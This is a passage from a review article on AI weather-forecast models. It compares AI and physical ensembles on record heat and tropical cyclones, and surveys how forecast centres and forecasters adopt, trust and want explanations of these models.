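Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids much of this problem, because both predict a range of outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with operational versions of GenCast and FGN for temperatures over land in 2022. FGN is a newer AI model that Google has released as WeatherNext 2. They also included a statistically corrected version of the physical ensemble, since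 weather services rarely use raw output.

| Ensemble | Improvement in predicting heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | 39–45% |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% |

The improvements are relative to the raw physical ensemble, and the ranges cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than in any of the physical ensemble's forecasts made 12 hours earlier.

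The results depend heavily on the choice of reference data. ERA5 had 622,799 heat records that year and ECMWF's operational analyses had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI ensembles clearly outperformed the physical ensemble when Wessel and colleagues used the operational analyses, but the results were mixed with ERA5. At 5,778 weather stations, FGN predicted records 10 to 19 per cent better than the physical ensemble, and GenCast 7 to 16 per cent better.

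For record heat in 2022, then, newer AI models outperformed physics-based ones. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind records, and their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. The records they tested were also local. A temperature new to London may be ordinary in Spain, so a model may be able to use examples from elsewhere. This may be why GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar problems with extrapolation because those models learn from the same historical data. According to Physics World, the team is now testing them.

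AI models have only partly closed the gap with physical models in forecasting tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 storms from 2021–2023 and 2025. FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physical ensemble did for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared, and GenCast did so for 78 per cent. But both AI models tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference on average.

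The relationship between wind and pressure was much more realistic. In ECMWF's analyses, the rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.88, compared with −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast. FGN achieved this even though its training score is calculated separately for each variable at each place and does not directly reward a correct relationship between them. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this does not mean the models have learned an explicit physical mechanism.

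### Missing physics, missing data and the training objective

Failures outside the training range have at least three possible causes, and the best way to distinguish them is to change one thing at a time. Sun's team isolated the effect of missing data by training versions of FourCastNet that differed only in which storms their training data contained, which showed that the missing storms caused the failure. But a model that had learned general rules from weaker cyclones might not have needed examples of strong ones. Researchers could test whether built-in physics can supply those rules by training a hybrid such as NeuralGCM on the same reduced data.

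The weak winds in newer cyclone forecasts may also come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds, and FGN and GenCast still produce intensities similar to ERA5's, even though their developers later fine-tuned both models on analyses with stronger storms. However, the models may have trouble with sharp peaks for other reasons.

The effect of the training objective is less clear. AI ensembles did well on record heat, but GenCast and FGN differ from the older models in design and training data as well as in objective. ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen make a closer comparison because they share a network design. ArchesWeather learned to predict the average outcome, while ArchesWeatherGen learned to generate possible outcomes. ArchesWeatherGen produced more realistic day-to-day variations, but neither model predicted more warming over land than over sea. The objective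 may therefore matter more for variability than for the response to warming. However, ArchesWeatherGen builds on ArchesWeather's predictions, which would tend to make their responses similar.

The work of Beucler and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test of the effect of missing physics. Adding conservation laws modestly improved their predictions of a climate 4 °C warmer. Comparing NeuralGCM with the other AIMIP models can't isolate the effect of its solver, because the models differ in too many other ways.

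None of these experiments establishes that models with physically sound explanations will succeed outside their training range. To test this, researchers would have to explain several models' predictions under familiar conditions, rank the models by how well the explanations fit known physics, and check whether the higher-ranked models performed better under new conditions. They might not, since the cyclone forecasts had a realistic relationship between wind and pressure even though their winds were too weak.

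Researchers could start with the AIMIP models, warming one patch of the sea at a time in the present climate and recording how each model's land temperatures respond. Baxter and colleagues cite such experiments with ACE2. If the models with the most physically reasonable responses also gave the most plausible results with the sea 4 °C warmer, that would be direct evidence of a link between the two. But the standard for "plausible" would have to come from theory and physical models, because no observations of such a climate exist.

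## Operational use and what forecasters ask for

Weather services began relying on AI models before researchers had settled most of these questions. ECMWF put AIFS into operation on 25 February 2025. In *Explainability can foster trust in artificial intelligence in geoscience*, published 20 days earlier, Dramsch, Kuglitsch and colleagues argue that people who do not understand a model may not trust it, which can keep it out of use in critical situations such as natural hazards. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) attributes slow adoption in operational forecasting to the black-box nature of deep networks.

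### How two forecast centres adopted AI models

ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day from October 2023 and published the results, as Moldovan and colleagues describe, so forecasters had about 16 months to compare its forecasts with the actual weather before it became operational. When it did, ECMWF (2025) cited its speed, a roughly thousandfold reduction in energy use, and gains of up to 20 per cent over leading physical models on measures such as tropical cyclone tracks.

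An ensemble of 51 forecasts followed on 1 July. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the AI ensemble predicted temperatures near the ground better than the physical one at every forecast length, but was worse for wind near the ground and for temperature high in the atmosphere. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has errors 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physical model for most variables, but tends to underestimate the intensity of tropical cyclones.

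Anyone can confirm all of this by comparing forecasts with observations, without knowing how AIFS produces the forecasts. The developers may have used explanations while building the model, but ECMWF's public case for it was about accuracy and cost.

The US National Hurricane Center started using Google DeepMind's hurricane model in 2025. New models usually take years to refine, but Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher quoted in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), says this one was already among the best at predicting a storm's path and strength by the end of that year's Atlantic season. Michael Lowry, a meteorologist who has advised the center, calls it the best-performing computer model "that we've ever seen".

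When Isaias, the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, formed in October, conventional models at first predicted it would head towards Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. One storm proves little, but McNoldy and Lowry are judging the model by its forecasts, which doesn't require knowing how it works.

Both centres also limited the risk. ECMWF runs AIFS beside its physical model, and eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that people still make the final decisions in hurricane forecasting. A black box is much easier to accept as one tool among several, because a forecaster can see when it disagrees with the others. Forecasters also began using the models before detailed study of them was complete. EGU's *Verification, diagnostic, and interpretability of AI models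 for weather forecasting*, a session at a 2026 geoscience conference, describes AI forecasts as already part of operations while in-depth assessment continues.

### What American forecasters rated as essential

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters from different offices of the US National Weather Service between October 2021 and May 2022. Before the interviews, the forecasters rated 20 kinds of information about a new forecasting tool as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for learning to use the tool and once for using it on the job.

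| Where at least half rated it essential | Kind of information |
|---|---|
| Learning and on the job | How accurate the tool is, alone and against other tools; how it fails; how it compares with observations; what its input variables are; being able to interact with it and see the inputs behind an output |
| Learning only | Why it works or fails; how it derives its output; what data its developers trained it on; what it predicted in past cases |
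| On the job only | How it compares with similar tools at the same time; how its predictions change from one run to the next |
| Neither (some examples) | How it weights each input; which information mattered most, as shown by rankings or heat maps; who developed it |

The forecasters wanted to know why a tool works or fails, mainly during training, when they had time to study the explanation. In both training and operational use, fewer than half wanted input rankings or attribution heat maps, which are what most explanation methods produce. The sample is small, and some of the forecasters may never have seen such a heat map, so this result does not show that they had tried heat maps and found them useless.

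In the interviews, each of the 16 forecasters examined one of two experimental tools. One used a random forest to predict severe hail, and the other used a convolutional network to predict what type of storm would form. The forecasters rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, read about six of its features, and rated it again. Ratings ranged from 2 to 8 at first and from 3.5 to 9 afterwards. Information about accuracy increased trust for 14 forecasters, and information about the technique did so for 13. All nine who saw the storm-type tool said that being able to interact with its output increased their trust. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the overall rise came from reading about the features rather than from spending an hour with the tool.

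One forecaster was happy to use a tool that performed well without knowing what was in it. Another said, "I don't trust black boxes", and wanted both to understand a tool and to see it in action. This forecaster's rating of the hail tool rose from 2 to 8, but they still wanted to try it themselves before trusting it further.

A third forecaster described a case where an explanation would have helped. The storm tool had predicted a supercell, a long-lived rotating storm, behind a line of other storms, where the forecaster would not have expected one. They said that knowing the inputs would let them check whether a track of rotating air was responsible for the prediction. A map of the rotation could confirm that the track existed, but they would need an explanation of the network to tell whether the track had affected the prediction.

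Several forecasters trusted the tools more because the predictions matched their own understanding of storms. Such agreement is a reasonable first check, but relying on it risks the same confirmation bias as judging an explanation by its plausibility. Cains and colleagues suggest studying what forecasters do when an explanation conflicts with their understanding of the atmosphere, which would be a much harder test of whether explanations help.

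### Larger samples and global models

Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML*, added 13 interviews about coastal fog to the same 16, so the two studies are not independent. Twelve of the 29 forecasters learned only at the end that the tool they had reviewed used AI, and none of the 12 thought less of it. Several said they cared more about how accurate and helpful a product was than about how it was built, though one thought it was especially important to know what data an AI tool was trained on.

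Nobody in the study said they opposed AI, but Wirz and colleagues point out that forecasters may have been reluctant to tell the researchers, and that opponents may have declined to take part. McGovern (2025) summarizes the interviews in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* and lists opacity as one of several worries. Others include rare events missing from the training data, too little hands-on experience, overreliance and losing the job to a machine.

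Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025) examined the supposed link between opacity and reluctance in a larger survey, *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*. They note that researchers' accounts of hesitant forecasters were anecdotal. They surveyed participants at a 2021 American experiment in severe weather forecasting, and McGovern gives the sample as 133 forecasters, researchers and students. The participants judged machine-learning products much as they judged other products. Operational forecasters, researchers and academics disagreed more about what makes a new product succeed. Harrison and colleagues still conclude that developers should be able to explain how their products behave, and that users need thorough training.

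Most of these tools were add-ons that turned a physical model's output into a probability of hail, fog or a certain type of storm. Forecasters might react differently to a model that replaces the physical one. In spring 2024, Madsen and co-workers asked participants in the same annual experiment to rate seven-day forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet V2 and the American physical model GFS. McGovern reports that GFS had the highest average rating and was the favourite on 11 of 20 days. GraphCast's average was statistically similar, and the other two scored lower.

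The participants preferred GFS more often than it scored better on objective measures, probably because its forecasts contained more realistic detail. Familiarity with GFS may have helped too. If detail was the reason, forecasters were penalising the blurring found in physical checks of released models. This is fairly good evidence that they care about physically realistic output, but it doesn't concern explanations of how a model works.

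The participants were impressed by the AI models but thought the models needed more work before operational use. ECMWF's first AI model, AIFS, became operational nine months later, but it was not among those the participants had rated.

### Korean forecasters try an explanation

The studies so far mostly asked forecasters what they would want. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, built explanations to order and then asked forecasters to try them. Their network takes an hour of radar images and predicts no rain, light rain or heavy rain for each of the next six hours. In a year of meetings with Korea's meteorological research institute, the team identified three things that users wanted to know:

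1. How accurate the model is for different types of rainfall, such as monsoon fronts and isolated thunderstorms.
2. Why it expects a rain cell to grow, move or disappear.
3. How confident it is at each place.

Only the second asks for the reasons behind a prediction. The other two are about how far to rely on it.

For confidence, the team adjusted the model's stated probabilities so that they better matched how often it was right. They measured the remaining mismatch with

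calibration error = weighted average of |accuracy − stated confidence|

taken over groups of predictions with similar confidence. A model that is 90 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time has an error of 30 percentage points. At six hours, the adjustment reduced the error from 32 points to 0.3. At four hours it only fell from 23 to 17.

To explain the model's predictions, Kim and colleagues compared several attribution methods by hiding the parts of the radar image that each method ranked as most important. Accuracy fell fastest when they used the rankings from integrated gradients, so they chose that method. Experts then examined three cases. In one, the highlighted area matched the place where moist air from two seas met and rose along a mountain range. In another, the heat map highlighted the edge of the radar's range, probably because the rain was arriving from beyond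 it. The team regards this as an artifact, but it may accurately describe the model's behavior, since the model has no data from beyond the radar's range.

Averaged over 75 cases, the attributions also showed that a prediction depended on radar data within about 150 kilometres. Rain moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so for predictions three or more hours ahead, the model may have to predict rain that is still outside the area it uses. Forecasters could keep this limit in mind every day without looking at another heat map.

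Four forecasters from the Korean weather service tested the finished interface. They trusted the predictions more when explanations came with them. But they found the attribution maps hard to understand and doubted they would use either the maps or the confidence display in practice, because they often have to decide quickly.

Greater trust helps only if the model is reliable. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the forecasters could spot bad predictions more easily, and a persuasive but false explanation might have raised trust just as much. Four people are also far too few to settle whether attribution maps are useful. The result may partly reflect this model's radar input, which shows where rain is but not the temperature, moisture and wind that cause it.

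### Preferences, behaviour and the meaning of "demand"

In the Korean study, users asked for the reasons behind a prediction, but forecasters who received them as a heat map doubted they would use it. Survey respondents can easily call an explanation useful, but on a busy shift, reading one takes time away from observations and other models. Cains and colleagues acknowledge that what people say they will do can differ from what they do, and recommend studying forecasters during real training and operations.

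Adoption records avoid this problem but have others. The decisions at ECMWF and the hurricane center are strong evidence that services will use a model they cannot explain, but much weaker evidence that explanations are unnecessary. Institutions decide which models to run, but individual forecasters decide how much weight to give them. A widely used model can also have a fault that nobody has found because the weather that would expose it has not happened yet.

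An experiment could test whether explanations improve forecasters' judgement or only increase their trust in a model. Researchers could give two groups of forecasters the same AI model, show explanations to only one group, and include cases in which the model is badly wrong. If the explanations improve judgement, the group that sees them should follow the model more often than the other group when it is right and less often when it is wrong. If they only increase trust, that group will follow the model more often in both cases.

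### Different users of the same forecast

Higgs and colleagues argue that a technically valid explanation may still be of limited use to a particular person. Suppose an AI model predicts that a hurricane will make landfall in three days but underestimates its winds. The developer needs to know which part of the model or its training data weakens the storm, while the forecaster needs to know whether the model usually underestimates such storms and by how much. *GeoXplain* (2026) describes a tool for developers that displays attributions inside the programming notebooks they already use and keeps each value attached to its variable, place, time and height.

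An emergency manager may have to decide whether to close a coastal road before a storm. If closing it costs $1 million and leaving it open during the storm would cost $20 million, closing it is worthwhile when the chance of the storm is above 5 per cent (1/20). A model that gives 3 per cent when the true chance is 10 per cent leads to the wrong decision, however clear its explanation. Higgs and colleagues expect decision makers and affected communities to have little interest in attribution maps, but say that these groups' experience can reveal where a model fails to meet practical needs.

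Climate scientists need explanations most, because they have no daily verification to rely on, but the surveys of forecasters contain very little about them. Users of satellite products are nearly as neglected; Höhl and colleagues found only one small user study.

According to TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*, 87.7 per cent of people in a survey of the British public were confident in forecasts from physical models, compared with 49.4 per cent for forecasts from machine-learning models. Few of them could explain how a physical model works, so the difference probably has more to do with familiarity and a long record than with transparency.

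### Formal requirements

Legal and professional rules could create demand for explanations even where forecasters do not ask for them. Higgs and colleagues suggest that the EU AI Act encourages explanation methods by imposing transparency duties on high-risk systems. But the Act's list of high-risk uses does not name weather forecasting or Earth observation, so these duties probably do not apply to an ordinary forecast model. They could apply if an operator used a model as a safety component in running an electricity grid, or to decide where to send emergency crews first.

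It is less clear whether the list covers satellite checks on farm payments. It includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits, but whether farm subsidies are such benefits is debatable.

Where the duties apply, the provider must make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must tell them about its accuracy and foreseeable risks. This is close to what the American forecasters rated as essential. A provider could supply much of this information with verification results and a list of known failures.

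In the United States, ACM, an organisation of certified meteorologists, doubts that AI-generated evidence meets the federal standards for expert testimony in court. It accepts that an expert witness may use information from machine learning as long as the conclusions are fully the expert's own. This makes a person answerable for the conclusions, which is a different safeguard from requiring an explanation of how the model reached its result. The World Meteorological Organization supports the WP-MIP comparison of AI and physical models, which evaluates forecasts but does not require anyone to explain them.
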